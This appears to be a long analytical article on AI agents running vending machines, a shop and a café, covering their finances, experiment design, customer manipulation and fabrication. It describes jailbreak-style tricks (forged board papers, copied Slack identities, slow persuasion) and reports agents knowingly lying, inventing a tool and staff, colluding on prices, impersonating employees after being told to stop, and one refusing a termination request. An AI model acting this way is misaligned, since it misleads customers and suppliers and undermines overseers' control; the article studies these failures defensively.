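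The second explanation involves no improvement in the agent. Suppose a shop loses $50 a week to employees who enjoy talking it into discounts. If half of them get bored and stop, the shop saves $25 a week with the same model, tools and instructions. An operator who had installed a new CEO that month would probably credit the CEO with the savings.

A shop's results depend heavily on its customers. The machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. The reporters were trying to break it, so their result does not measure how the shop would do with ordinary customers. Still, nobody should expect the margins from Anthropic's offices to carry over to a different building.

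Comparing the two phases also exaggerates the improvement, because one purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the first phase. A shop that only avoided repeating that purchase would have looked better in the second. I suspect that the checks, the visible costs and the newer models all helped, and that the CEO did little. I base this on how each change works, since Anthropic's profit figures would look much the same if the changes had contributed in quite different proportions.

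### A staggered rollout

With four machines, the operators could have learned more by introducing the changes at different times on different machines. The schedule below does this for three changes and keeps the model version fixed. The operators would draw lots to decide which machine gets which row.

| Machine | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco 1 | Original set-up | Required checks | Checks and visible costs | All three |
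| San Francisco 2 | Original set-up | Visible costs | Visible costs and CEO | All three |
| New York | Original set-up | CEO | CEO and checks | All three |
| London | Original set-up | Original set-up | Original set-up | Original set-up |

In weeks 5 to 8, each change runs alone on one machine while London stays unchanged. Suppose the margin at the first San Francisco machine rises from −10% to 8% after the checks are added, and London's rises from −10% to −4% over the same weeks because customers everywhere are losing interest in tricks. The estimated effect of the checks is the 18-point rise minus London's 6 points, or 12 points. Without London as a comparison, we would attribute all 18 points to the checks. Results from the later weeks show whether the changes still help when they run together.

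Each machine needs its own agent with its own notes, or lessons learned in New York will reach London through shared memory. The two San Francisco machines are a problem because employees can buy from whichever one is more generous. The operator also has to keep the prompts unchanged for sixteen weeks, which may be the hardest requirement to follow while watching an agent make obvious mistakes.

Four machines would still give only a rough answer. If a machine's weekly margin typically varies by 10 points by chance, the average of four weeks has a standard error of 5 points. The estimate above combines four such averages, so its standard error is 10 points, and an effect of 12 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the error takes four times as many weeks or machines.

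Individual price quotes are an easier source of data, because a shop may quote dozens of prices a week but produces only one weekly margin. The operator can check how many quotes were below cost. The operator can also send the same recorded customer requests to an old model and a new one and compare the prices they offer. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the customers' mood, though it would not show how customers respond. The simplest way to test the CEO agent is to switch it off for a month at two of the machines.

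### The shop and the café

Andon Market and the Stockholm café have wages and rent to pay, and their published finances are worse. The main figures for the shop come from Sources, at about the start of May 2026, and from an SFGate visit in September, quoted by Slashdot. For the café, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) gives the Associated Press figures for May. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) gives the June balance shown on a screen on the café's wall, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) covers the café's finances in November.

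| | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | $21,000-plus in the May report; 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) in the June report |
| Early figures | About $13,000 spent by about 1 May | Over $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by 11 May |
| Later balance | $60,000 in September | 18,486 kronor in June |
| Share of starting money gone | 40% | 93.8% |
| Model costs | Far above revenue in September | Equal to or above the day's revenue on many days in November |
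| Trade | Empty when SFGate's reporter arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon | Fewer than ten purchases on most days in November |

The shop's balance had fallen by $40,000 and the café's by less than $30,000. The café's percentage drop was much larger because the shop started with several times as much money. The balances also measure cash, not profit. Brooks reports that much of the café's early spending went on one-time set-up costs. Mona's first task list also included a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. The reports don't make clear who paid it, but if it came out of the café's budget, it accounts for most of the money spent by May, and deposits are usually refundable.

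The reports also don't explain why the starting sum differs. Andon Labs may have added money between May and June, or the reporters may have counted different things. The June screen showed the change in the balance since 15 March, a month before the café opened, so it covers the preparations. On the day of the June visit, the café lost another 715 kronor before lunch, and the remaining balance would have covered 26 such mornings. Since the café was still open in November with very few customers, Andon Labs has presumably put in more money.

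At Andon Market, the displayed balance probably leaves out some of the costs. It fell by $40,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month. Lichtenberg reports that the shop hired two full-time workers. If they earn $20 an hour, a modest wage for San Francisco, they cost about $6,900 a month before payroll taxes. That leaves about $1,100 a month for rent on a shopping street, stock, fittings and model use. Sales are unlikely to have covered the rest, because SFGate's reporter found that revenue was far below the cost of the model alone. More likely, Andon Labs pays the rent or some of the wages from another account, in which case the true loss is larger than the fall in the displayed balance.

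Some of the losses came from management errors. In April, mistakes in Luna's staff schedule closed the shop for three days, The Star reports, though rent was presumably still due. Mona missed the ordering deadline of its main wholesaler five times in the café's first weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Those fees were about 2% of the café's revenue in its first two weeks.

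By June, Andon Labs had replaced Mona's Gemini model with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Nextgov/FCW that the new version counted supplies down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell a table some cinnamon buns. When Nextgov/FCW visited, it had not ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. The switch makes the finances harder to interpret because it happened just as the excitement of the opening was wearing off. Project Vend had the same problem, but it had a London machine for comparison, while here there is only one café.

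### The cost of the model

Model costs can cause losses at much larger businesses too. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they drove the gross margin of Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to law firms, from about 50% to about −50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that other companies can adapt and run themselves. Andon Labs could try something similar, although a cheaper model might not save money overall if it forgot more bread orders.

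Much of a shop's model bill is fixed, unlike a law firm's, because the agent uses tokens to check stock, answer suppliers and message staff whether or not anyone comes in. When a café run this way has fewer than ten purchases a day, the high ratio of model costs to revenue mostly reflects the lack of customers.

A human manager would also do badly on this measure. One of Mona's early deals priced coffee at about $3.17 a cup, so ten single coffees would bring in about $32. If the model costs that much a day, it costs less than $1,000 a month, and it would be hard to hire a café manager in Stockholm for that. The agent may well be cheaper than a person, even if the café can't afford either. Nobody has published a comparison with a person running the same premises on the same budget, which would settle the question.

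### Whether humans could do better

In June 2026 Petersson told Lichtenberg that the vending machine at Anthropic had been "doing so well that it started to become a bit boring" after six months. After a year, Petersson said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." That claim was about vending, and Petersson called the café and the shop messier, so their losses do not refute it. But the losses are relevant to Petersson's forecast at the same event that AI could already run a vending business and was perhaps two years from running something like Walmart.

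The vending claim is plausible. Weekly margins were mostly positive by the end of 2025, models have improved since then, and even an excellent manager would have little opportunity to stand out when running an office fridge. But Petersson gave no figures. Six months into the trial, when the machine was supposedly becoming boring, Anthropic was still reporting that the agents needed a great deal of human support. If that support continued, the fair comparison is between a person running the fridge and an agent with several people helping it. Andon Labs could test the claim inexpensively by giving an experienced vending operator one of the machines for three months, with the same starting balance and customers, and counting everyone's hours.

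In April Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for exposing the failures of AI agents, not as a commercial venture. That is a fair reason to keep a loss-making café open, but profit is still relevant because Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably. The café's balance, which is displayed on a wall, is also one of the few results that visitors can see.

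### Novelty trade and lasting trade

A good deal of the café's early sales came from purchases that an ordinary café would not get. It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. A customer who wanted to give away free coffee paid $952 for 300 prepaid cups, which the café still had to make, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue figure includes both payments, they make up 27% of it.

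Sales then seem to have slowed quickly. By 11 May, a little over three weeks after opening, they totalled just over $5,700. That implies about $1,000 in the nine or so days after the first fortnight, or a little over $110 a day, compared with more than $330 a day before. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different reports, and the Associated Press may have collected its number some days before publishing it. But a slowdown is consistent with the handful of daily purchases in November.

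SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted in April that most of Andon Market's revenue would come from AI-obsessed tourists who wanted to photograph the phone and perhaps buy a mug. A staff member told Sources that the most consistent thing customers did was try to barter with Luna. By September the tourists had apparently thinned out. An hour into a shift, a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in and that both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

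Novelty had the opposite effect on the office machines. Anthropic's employees worked a few steps from the fridge and bought from it regularly, and the novelty was in tricking the agent. As it wore off, they pushed less for bargains. Fading interest may therefore have raised the margins in Project Vend while it emptied the café, and neither change is much evidence of how well the business was managed.

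To separate the two kinds of trade, an operator could record how many purchases come from returning customers, and report prepaid deals, sponsorships and souvenirs separately. Sales in the sixth month are more informative than sales in the first. The operator could also stop advertising the AI for a few weeks and let the barista take orders in the normal way. Customers who keep coming back then presumably like the coffee, as Nextgov/FCW's reporter did.

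## Testing the agent against customers who push

AI companies train chat assistants to do what people ask, but a shopkeeper has to refuse many requests and answer others with a higher price. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in Project Vend came from this mismatch, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model's tendency to please the person it is talking to at the expense of truth or its task is called *sycophancy*. In August 2025 Andon Labs described all its vending agents, which had run on a total of six language models, as very sycophantic.

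In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Petersson says Andon Labs had wanted Claudius to act more like an entrepreneur. An entrepreneur who gets a request for an unusual product might wait to see whether five other people want it too, but Claudius just ordered it.

Eagerness to please explains only some bad deals. An agent may give in to a request it should refuse, but it may also accept a customer's claim to be in charge without proof, or fail to notice that a deal is absurd even when nobody is pressing for it. These failures need different remedies. Firmer instructions may help an agent refuse discounts, but it would still need a way to verify that a Slack account belongs to the boss.

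### Giving in to requests

In the first phase of Project Vend, customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In *Autonomous Organizations*, The Cognitive Revolution's August 2025 interview with Andon Labs' founders, Petersson recalls a customer who got free chips by claiming they were poor and had lost their food stamps.

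Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, a snack that cost the shop $2 and normally sold for $2.50 would sell at a loss, for about $1.88. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Poor notes might explain this, but sycophancy would also produce it, since Claudius agreed first with the employee who objected to discounts and then with those who wanted them.

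The metal cubes lost money because of both customer pressure and poor pricing. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that employees invented discount codes, that one of them got 100% off, and that cube sales on a single day in April cut Claudius's net worth by 17%. A list of valid codes would have stopped the invented ones, but Anthropic also found cubes priced below cost, which would have lost money even if every customer had paid the asking price.

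Adding the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, did little to make the business firmer with customers. Backlund, Petersson's co-founder, told Latent Space that Seymour Cash would start out strict, then allow an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. This fits Seymour Cash's record of granting far more requests than it refused. Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath their instructions, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out. A simpler explanation is that Seymour Cash heard about customers mainly from Claudius, which the customers had already persuaded.

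### Accepting unproven authority

Some customers made false claims instead of asking for favours. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes how a team member got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. Claudius could have avoided this loss by checking its messages for the promise, if it still had access to them.

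The staff vote that Claudius organised to name the new CEO agent went wrong in a similar way. One person claimed the support of Apple's chief executive and all of Apple's employees, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to that person's suggestion. According to Anthropic, another employee then claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. The same employee proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", and Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO of the business.

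Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back from this "imposter CEO". Petersson says instead that the winner persuaded Claudius the vote was about who should be CEO, got friends to vote, and resigned the next day. In both accounts, Claudius let customers turn a vote on a name into an appointment. It had no list of eligible voters and no rule about who could appoint a manager. Andon Labs has also seen an agent create its own board of directors and make a trusted customer the chairman.

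The impersonation that got customers an offer of $5 MacBooks was more serious, although the approval step stopped the order. It worked largely because of the scaffold, which gave Andon Labs' agents only each Slack user's name, so two users with the same name looked almost identical. Some people noticed this and created a profile matching an Andon Labs employee's. A more suspicious model might have questioned the price, but it would still have had no good way to identify the customer. The remedy is to give the agent a unique account number for each user and to set permissions to change prices in software rather than through the conversation.

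### The Happy Hour

Agents can also make absurd deals under little or no pressure. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that tried to buy five items at roughly $500 each with about $1,600 in the bank. When the system rejected the order, the agent bought three and left itself about $100.

The $1 Happy Hour promotion was the most extreme example, and the messages show how the credit deal came about. A customer who saw nothing to buy asked about credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then offered $1,000 for a thousand of these $50 credits. The agent misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been safe. When the customer asked it to do the math correctly, it raised the credit to $50,000.

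Because the customer paid out of the new credit, the shop received no cash and owed $49,000. A cash payment would also have left it $49,000 short, with $1,000 in hand and $50,000 owed. The agent deducted $13 for the customer's other orders and recorded $48,987 of remaining credit. That figure understates the problem, because the credit would have bought nearly 49,000 items at Happy Hour prices.

Throughout the conversation, the agent rated its customers out of ten for "trust" and "business", because a customer had asked it to include these scores in every message. The customer who took the $50,000 of credit scored ten for both. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more focused on the scores than on profit. If so, a customer had given the agent a new goal just by asking it to change the format of its messages. At Anthropic, staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular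 emoji or sign-off, a harmless-looking request that also let customers change the agent's standing instructions.

When the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance, it reported about $493,345 in costs and $40 in revenue. If that revenue came from 40 items sold at $1 each, the items would have cost the shop an average of more than $12,000 each, so a few very expensive special orders, such as the Cybertruck, probably account for most of the costs.

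Almost none of this money was spent. The $493,345 was the agent's own estimate, made while it was still asking whether to revise pending orders. It later cancelled orders from the promotion. Andon Labs doesn't say what happened to the credit, but the shop could not have honoured it in full, because the agent reported only about $1,001 in its account. Even that balance is doubtful. The agent said the shop risked bankruptcy without the customer's $1,000 "investment", which the customer had paid in credit. If the balance included that credit, the shop had only about $1 in real money. Any stock that customers had already taken for $1 was a real loss, though probably a small one.

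### The Wall Street Journal trial

After its own employees tired of tricking Claudius, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases. Wilkins recounts the newspaper's three-week experiment in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, an article for the news site Futurism. Claudius started with $1,000 and did much the same job as in Anthropic's office. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 per order without approval.

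At first, Claudius told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It became easier to persuade after the newspaper opened the Slack channel to some 70 journalists. Over 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long talked it into holding an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours in which everything was free. *With a Thankful Heart*, a personal newsletter, describes a journalist who convinced Claudius that it was a communist machine from 1962 and should give away its stock to honour the proletariat. Another colleague told it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices soon fell to zero again. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy.

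A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, far above the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved the order. If so, either the approval step failed too or the approver wanted to see what would happen. Backlund had said in August 2025 that Andon Labs was "very lenient" about big purchases and would refuse only extreme ones, such as a $6,000 titanium cube. That policy is reasonable for an experiment, but it means some of the losses in these trials reflect what the operators were willing to allow.

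The summaries differ on when Seymour Cash arrived. Wilkins describes both agents as present from the start. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the business ended more than $1,000 in the red and that Anthropic then introduced a second version with Seymour Cash as CEO. Slashdot's order fits better with Anthropic's statement that the reporters tested both set-ups. If that order is right, the known loss came from Claudius working alone, and there is no separate figure for the version with a CEO. The size of the loss is also unclear, because a final balance of −$1,000 would mean the shop lost about $2,000, including its starting money.

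Seymour Cash stopped the free promotion, but Long responded with forged papers in which "the board" suspended the agent's decision-making power and all for-profit vending. The agent resisted for a while and then gave in, and everything was free again. A human manager could have phoned a board member, but the agents had only the papers, which came from the same people who wanted free snacks. An operator can guard against such forgeries by accepting changes of management only through an account that customers cannot use.

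Graham called the result "enormous progress". The claim has some merit even though the shop ended in debt, because customers in the first phase could often get a discount just by asking, while it took 140 messages to bring about the free-for-all. Still, that much resistance offers limited protection in a newsroom, where plenty of people are willing to send 140 messages.

The table separates the money that the shops lost from the sums that never left the agents' messages.

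| Case | What the agent agreed to | What the shop lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-one discounts and cubes | Invented codes, prices below cost, free items | Real money, including 17% of net worth in one day |
| Supposed earlier promise | A discount it had not offered | $200 |
| Happy Hour credit | $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Probably little or nothing |
| Happy Hour orders | Goods costing about $493,345 for $40 | Probably little, because the agent cancelled orders |
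| Copied identity | MacBooks at $5 each | Nothing; nobody placed the order |
| Wall Street Journal | Free stock, a PlayStation, wine, a fish | At least $1,000 |

### What the agents refused

The agents were much better at refusing harmful requests than at refusing bad deals. In the first phase, Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Lewis-Kraus reports that it refused to stock methamphetamine, the very strong liquor Everclear, and medieval weapons. It also usually resisted well-known tricks, such as a story that a kidnapped grandmother would die unless Claudius cooperated.

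This is probably because AI companies train their models heavily to refuse requests for weapons and drugs, and such a request looks much the same in a shop as in a chat window. A discount is harmless in most conversations, so the model has to work out from the shop's accounts that a particular discount is a mistake.

The refusals were not completely reliable. *With a Thankful Heart* quotes the newsroom agent offering to stock "stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear". The newsletter is a second-hand source and the quote shows only an offer, but an operator should not assume that the model's training will make it refuse everything a shop shouldn't sell.

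Fortune's journalists tested a newer agent, Vendo, in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that it refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. It also rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. An ordinary shop would lose sales through some of these refusals, since edible insects are a normal product and marijuana is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place.

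Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Whether it should have refused depends on who was asking, because a customer shouldn't be able to close a shop with one message but the operator must be able to. A follow-up test could send the same request from the operator's account. Whatever the result, the operator should be able to cut off the agent's tools without its agreement.

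### Whether hostile insiders are a fair test

Andon Labs' founders disagree about how realistic these customers are. Petersson thinks AI labs are probably a less realistic setting than the company's simulation, because researchers there treat the agent as a mascot to play with. Backlund replied that people will try to trick any agent they can chat with. Petersson agreed, but pointed out that customers who didn't know a language model ran the machine would behave differently.

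Both points are easier to weigh with a simple formula:

expected loss = customers × share who try × share who succeed × loss per success

Suppose a shop has 5,000 customers a month, one in 100 tries to trick the agent, one in ten of those succeeds, and each success costs the shop $200. The shop loses $1,000 a month. In an office full of AI researchers, a far higher share of customers try, so the total loss there is a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose. The success rate and the loss per success are more useful, but both need some adjustment because insiders know more about models and have more time. Insiders also mostly do it for fun, while a thief would have more reason to repeat a trick that worked.

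Tricks can also spread. If someone posts one online and two customers in 100 then try it, half of them successfully, the same shop loses $10,000 a month. Insider tests therefore probably exaggerate how often an ordinary shop would face an attack, but the weaknesses they find are real, and someone in a public deployment will eventually find them too. Evidence from outside AI companies supports Backlund. Fortune's staff immediately tried to break Vendo, and visitors to Andon Market often try to barter with Luna, though both groups knew they were dealing with an AI.

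Project Vend may also exaggerate the risk, because Anthropic added no new guardrails or *classifiers* (separate models that screen messages) to defend against manipulation. A commercial operator could add them. But employees who get bored stop finding weaknesses, so a quiet month doesn't prove that the agent has become harder to trick.

The length of the conversation seems to matter a great deal. Backlund said that Claude usually resisted attempts to persuade it in one or two messages, but always came to believe a story built up slowly over ten or more. Short attempts did work in the cases of the 164,000 votes and the free chips. If Backlund is right, a test made up of single requests will make the agent look far more resistant than it is.

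Petersson also observed that a model asked directly whether an action is illegal or wrong will answer correctly, but someone who tricks it into taking the action can keep it from recognizing the problem. This suggests having a second model review each proposed deal without seeing the conversation that led to it. A friendly customer could not influence a reviewer that sees only "$50,000 of credit, price $1,000". Andon Labs has experimented with a similar setup, in which a trusted model edits an agent's replies before they go out or the system blocks them, but it has not published success rates.

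An operator can test for each failure separately using one product. Suppose a mug costs the shop $8 and sells for $12. One tester keeps asking to buy it for $5. Another asks once, claiming that head office has approved the price. A third politely orders 500 mugs at 12 cents each, as if that were the normal price. The operator could run each test in a new conversation, and again after twenty friendly messages, to see which failures the agent has and whether long conversations make them worse.

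### What newer models have changed

By 2026 Backlund found that Claudius, running on the latest Sonnet model, was generally better at not setting prices too low, so it needed a strict CEO less. Petersson links the change to newer training with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. Neither founder gave figures. It is also encouraging that Vendo rejected the forged letter, after the newsroom agents had accepted forged board papers. But the two tests are hard to compare, because Vendo faced a single letter, while Long had sent Claudius 140 messages before producing any documents.

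Newer models may also have the opposite fault. The trade publication Vending Times reports on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but it broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. The models also began to coordinate their prices. Opus 5 was competing against other models, so the results don't show how it would treat human customers, and Petersson noted that it was unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment.

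A test that counted only giveaways would have rated Opus 5 an excellent shopkeeper. An operator who switches to a firmer model should also check whether that model keeps its promises to customers who never push.

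## Checking for false statements, forgotten facts and runaway language

Customers rely on what an agent tells them about prices, stock and deliveries. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that its vending agents sometimes gave people plainly wrong information, for instance about the status of special orders. A false statement that an agent presents as fact is a *fabrication*, whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone. Deception is a narrower term because it also requires the agent to have had some grasp that the statement was false.

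Andon Labs thinks most of these fabrications were unintentional. The correct information might have dropped out of the context window, or the agent might not have used a tool that would have verified its claim. The agent usually apologised and corrected itself once someone objected. The company also found several cases that it cautiously described as closer to intentional deception, but when it announced the findings on the forum LessWrong, Andon Labs (2025) wrote of "deliberate deception". The difference between a mistake and deception matters to an operator because a better order record will help an agent that forgot, but not one that had the record and contradicted it.

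### Four questions about a false statement

In the earlier example of an agent telling a customer that a parcel has shipped, suppose nobody has ordered the goods. The operator can first reconstruct the exact text the model received before it replied and check whether it included the order's real status. If it did, the agent hadn't forgotten the status, but it may have overlooked one line among thousands, so this alone doesn't establish intent. If the status was missing, the agent probably didn't lie about the parcel, although it did claim to know something it didn't.

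The operator should then ask whether the agent could have checked its claim. If it had no order-tracking tool, the honest reply was "I don't know". If it had a working tool and ignored it, it was careless, but that doesn't show whether it was lying, because a lying agent would skip the check too. It is much more suspicious if the agent checks, gets the right answer and then tells the customer the opposite.

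A model's recorded reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it knew a statement was false. Many models write out intermediate steps before they reply. If a model wrote there that a parcel hadn't shipped but the customer wanted good news, and then told the customer it had shipped, that would strongly suggest a deliberate lie. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception is much weaker evidence of honesty. Andon Labs tells its reasoning models to output a summary of their reasoning, because some would otherwise show only their tool calls. It acknowledges that a more capable model could keep its real motives out of any text it knew people were monitoring.

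A final check is whether the agent persisted after someone corrected it. A quick retraction fits an honest mistake, but a sycophantic agent will also confess to a lie it never told. Persistence is better evidence of risk than of motive, because it does more harm but may only mean that the model is treating its own earlier messages as reliable information.

If the answers are still ambiguous, the operator can replay the conversation ten times with the original text and ten times with the order record pasted above the customer's question. If the agent gives the false answer eight times in the first set and once in the second, missing information was probably the main cause. If it gives the false answer eight times in both, a better record won't fix the problem. Another ten runs could include a sentence telling the agent that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, which would show how much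 of the problem comes from a tendency to give helpful-sounding answers.

### An invented tool, an invented team and an invented inspection

In one of Andon Labs' cases, Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was interacting with Amazon. The agent said it used an internal script that logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the final page for a person to click. No such script existed. When Backlund asked for details, the agent described the software, the stored login cookies and the sequence of steps. Backlund then suggested it was lying. The agent replied that it intended no deception and that its list of tools didn't include the script because the script ran on a separate server. It then supplied a name for the script, five inputs and a checkout link that supposedly expired after 15 minutes.

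Backlund warned that the company might replace the agent's model or shut it down, and asked whether it was completely sure the tool existed. The agent didn't answer the question. It offered to stop filling carts and asked a card holder to order a $299 Apple Watch.

The agent almost certainly had access to the truth, because a model needs a list of its tools to use them, and the agent referred to that list. It could also have checked by trying to run the script. But Andon Labs published no reasoning from this exchange, so the main evidence of intent is that the agent persisted with its story. Part of the story also has an innocent explanation. A person really did complete each purchase, so the agent may have known how the process ended and made up a plausible beginning. That would explain the first answer better than the excuse about the separate server.

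The invented pricing team came from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Petersson asked the agent who made sure that its prices were fair. It described four roles in a pricing and finance team and said that at least two of them had input into every price change. When Petersson asked for names, the agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate "real names". It then chose four generic ones, including Alex Martinez and Priya Patel, and presented them as colleagues.

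The agent's reasoning shows that it knew it had invented the names. What it believed about the team is less clear, because it called the names placeholders and never considered whether the team existed. Petersson didn't correct the agent in the published exchange, so we can't tell whether it would have persisted if he had.

The safety inspection report is the strongest evidence of knowing deception. Petersson asked an agent running on the same model for the latest monthly inspection document, which did not exist. In its recorded reasoning, the agent recognized that it had no file and no tool for fetching one. It considered asking for the file's name or location, which would have been reasonable, but also whether the rules allowed it to fabricate data. It concluded about emailing the document, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

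The agent sent Petersson a made-up link and a summary that reported no fire hazards, and claimed to have emailed the full report. It had access to the correct information, and it wrote in its reasoning that some of what it was about to say was false. The only purpose it gave there was to satisfy a persistent request. This is good evidence that the agent knowingly said something false, but not that it planned to get anyone to use an unsafe machine.

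Andon Labs' founders asked the questions in all three cases, and some questions presupposed what the agent then invented. "Who is on your team?" presupposes a team, so it is more likely to prompt a list of people than "Do you have a team?" The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would receive such answers.

Luna's two false claims at Andon Market are harder to classify. Luna falsely said that the shop sold tea and that Luna had signed the lease. It could have checked the claim about tea against its own stock records. That claim seems best explained as a plausible guess, because gift shops often sell tea and Luna had little to gain from a false claim.

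Forgetting cannot explain Luna's claim that it signed the lease, because the founders, not Luna, signed it. If Luna's records didn't say who had signed, it may have assumed that it did what a shop's owner would normally do. But the claim also made Luna's role sound larger, and an outsider who can't see its reasoning cannot rule out that Luna intended this. To investigate, an operator could replay the interview question with the signed lease included in Luna's context.

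A fabrication can do serious harm whatever the intent. Anthropic reports that in the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. If that account name had belonged to a stranger, the stranger would have received the money. The scaffold should insert payment details, safety records and order numbers from a fixed source, so the model never has to compose them.

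### Newer models and lies that pay

According to Andon Labs, nearly all the examples of deception it found in 2025 involved an agent inventing something to please a customer. The most detailed results on 2026 models show a different motive, but they come from a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and faces problems that include hostile suppliers. Each model's headline score is an average of five runs.

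In this simulation, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview acted deceptively, such as by lying about having paid refunds, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company found no such deception by Opus 4.8, although that model still fixed prices with competitors. Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

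Fable 5's reasoning contains unusually explicit references to being in a simulation. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that treats its customers as simulated may behave better in a real shop, where people can lose money, so these results are a reason to test for such lies there but don't show that they will occur.

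Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

Some denials in the simulation may be memory failures. Futurism describes how Claude deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and then, several simulated months later, denied having done so. By then, the record of that advice could easily have left the context window. We would need evidence that the agent's notes still mentioned the advice, and that the agent had read them, to call the denial a lie.

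In one real example of a falsehood with a practical aim, PYMNTS reports that the café's agent, Mona, sent emails to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. It did so again under another colleague's name after being told to stop, according to the same report. Lies told to please customers tend to show up in the accounts because they usually cost the business money. A lie that gets a lower price from a supplier improves the accounts, so an operator will find it only by reading the agent's outgoing messages.

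### The identity episode of March and April 2025

Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, produced its strangest fabrications over two days of the first phase. On the afternoon of 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius sent hostile messages and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then began to write as if it were human.

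On the morning of 1 April, Claudius said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make physical deliveries. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually recognised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius told the employees it had been modified as a joke, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

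Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It points out that Claudius had discovered some of the misleading parts of its set-up, such as the description of Slack as email. The instructions may also have contributed by (despite calling Claudius a digital agent) making it a business owner with a name and a "home office", because most business owners in a model's training text are human. This is only a guess, and Claudius had the same instructions on other days without claiming to be human.

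Correcting Claudius led to more fabrications, and the story that ended the episode was also false. Its behaviour afterwards suggested a full recovery, but its notes contained a meeting that never happened. Because an agent relies on its notes for its own history, an operator should delete or label false entries after an episode like this.

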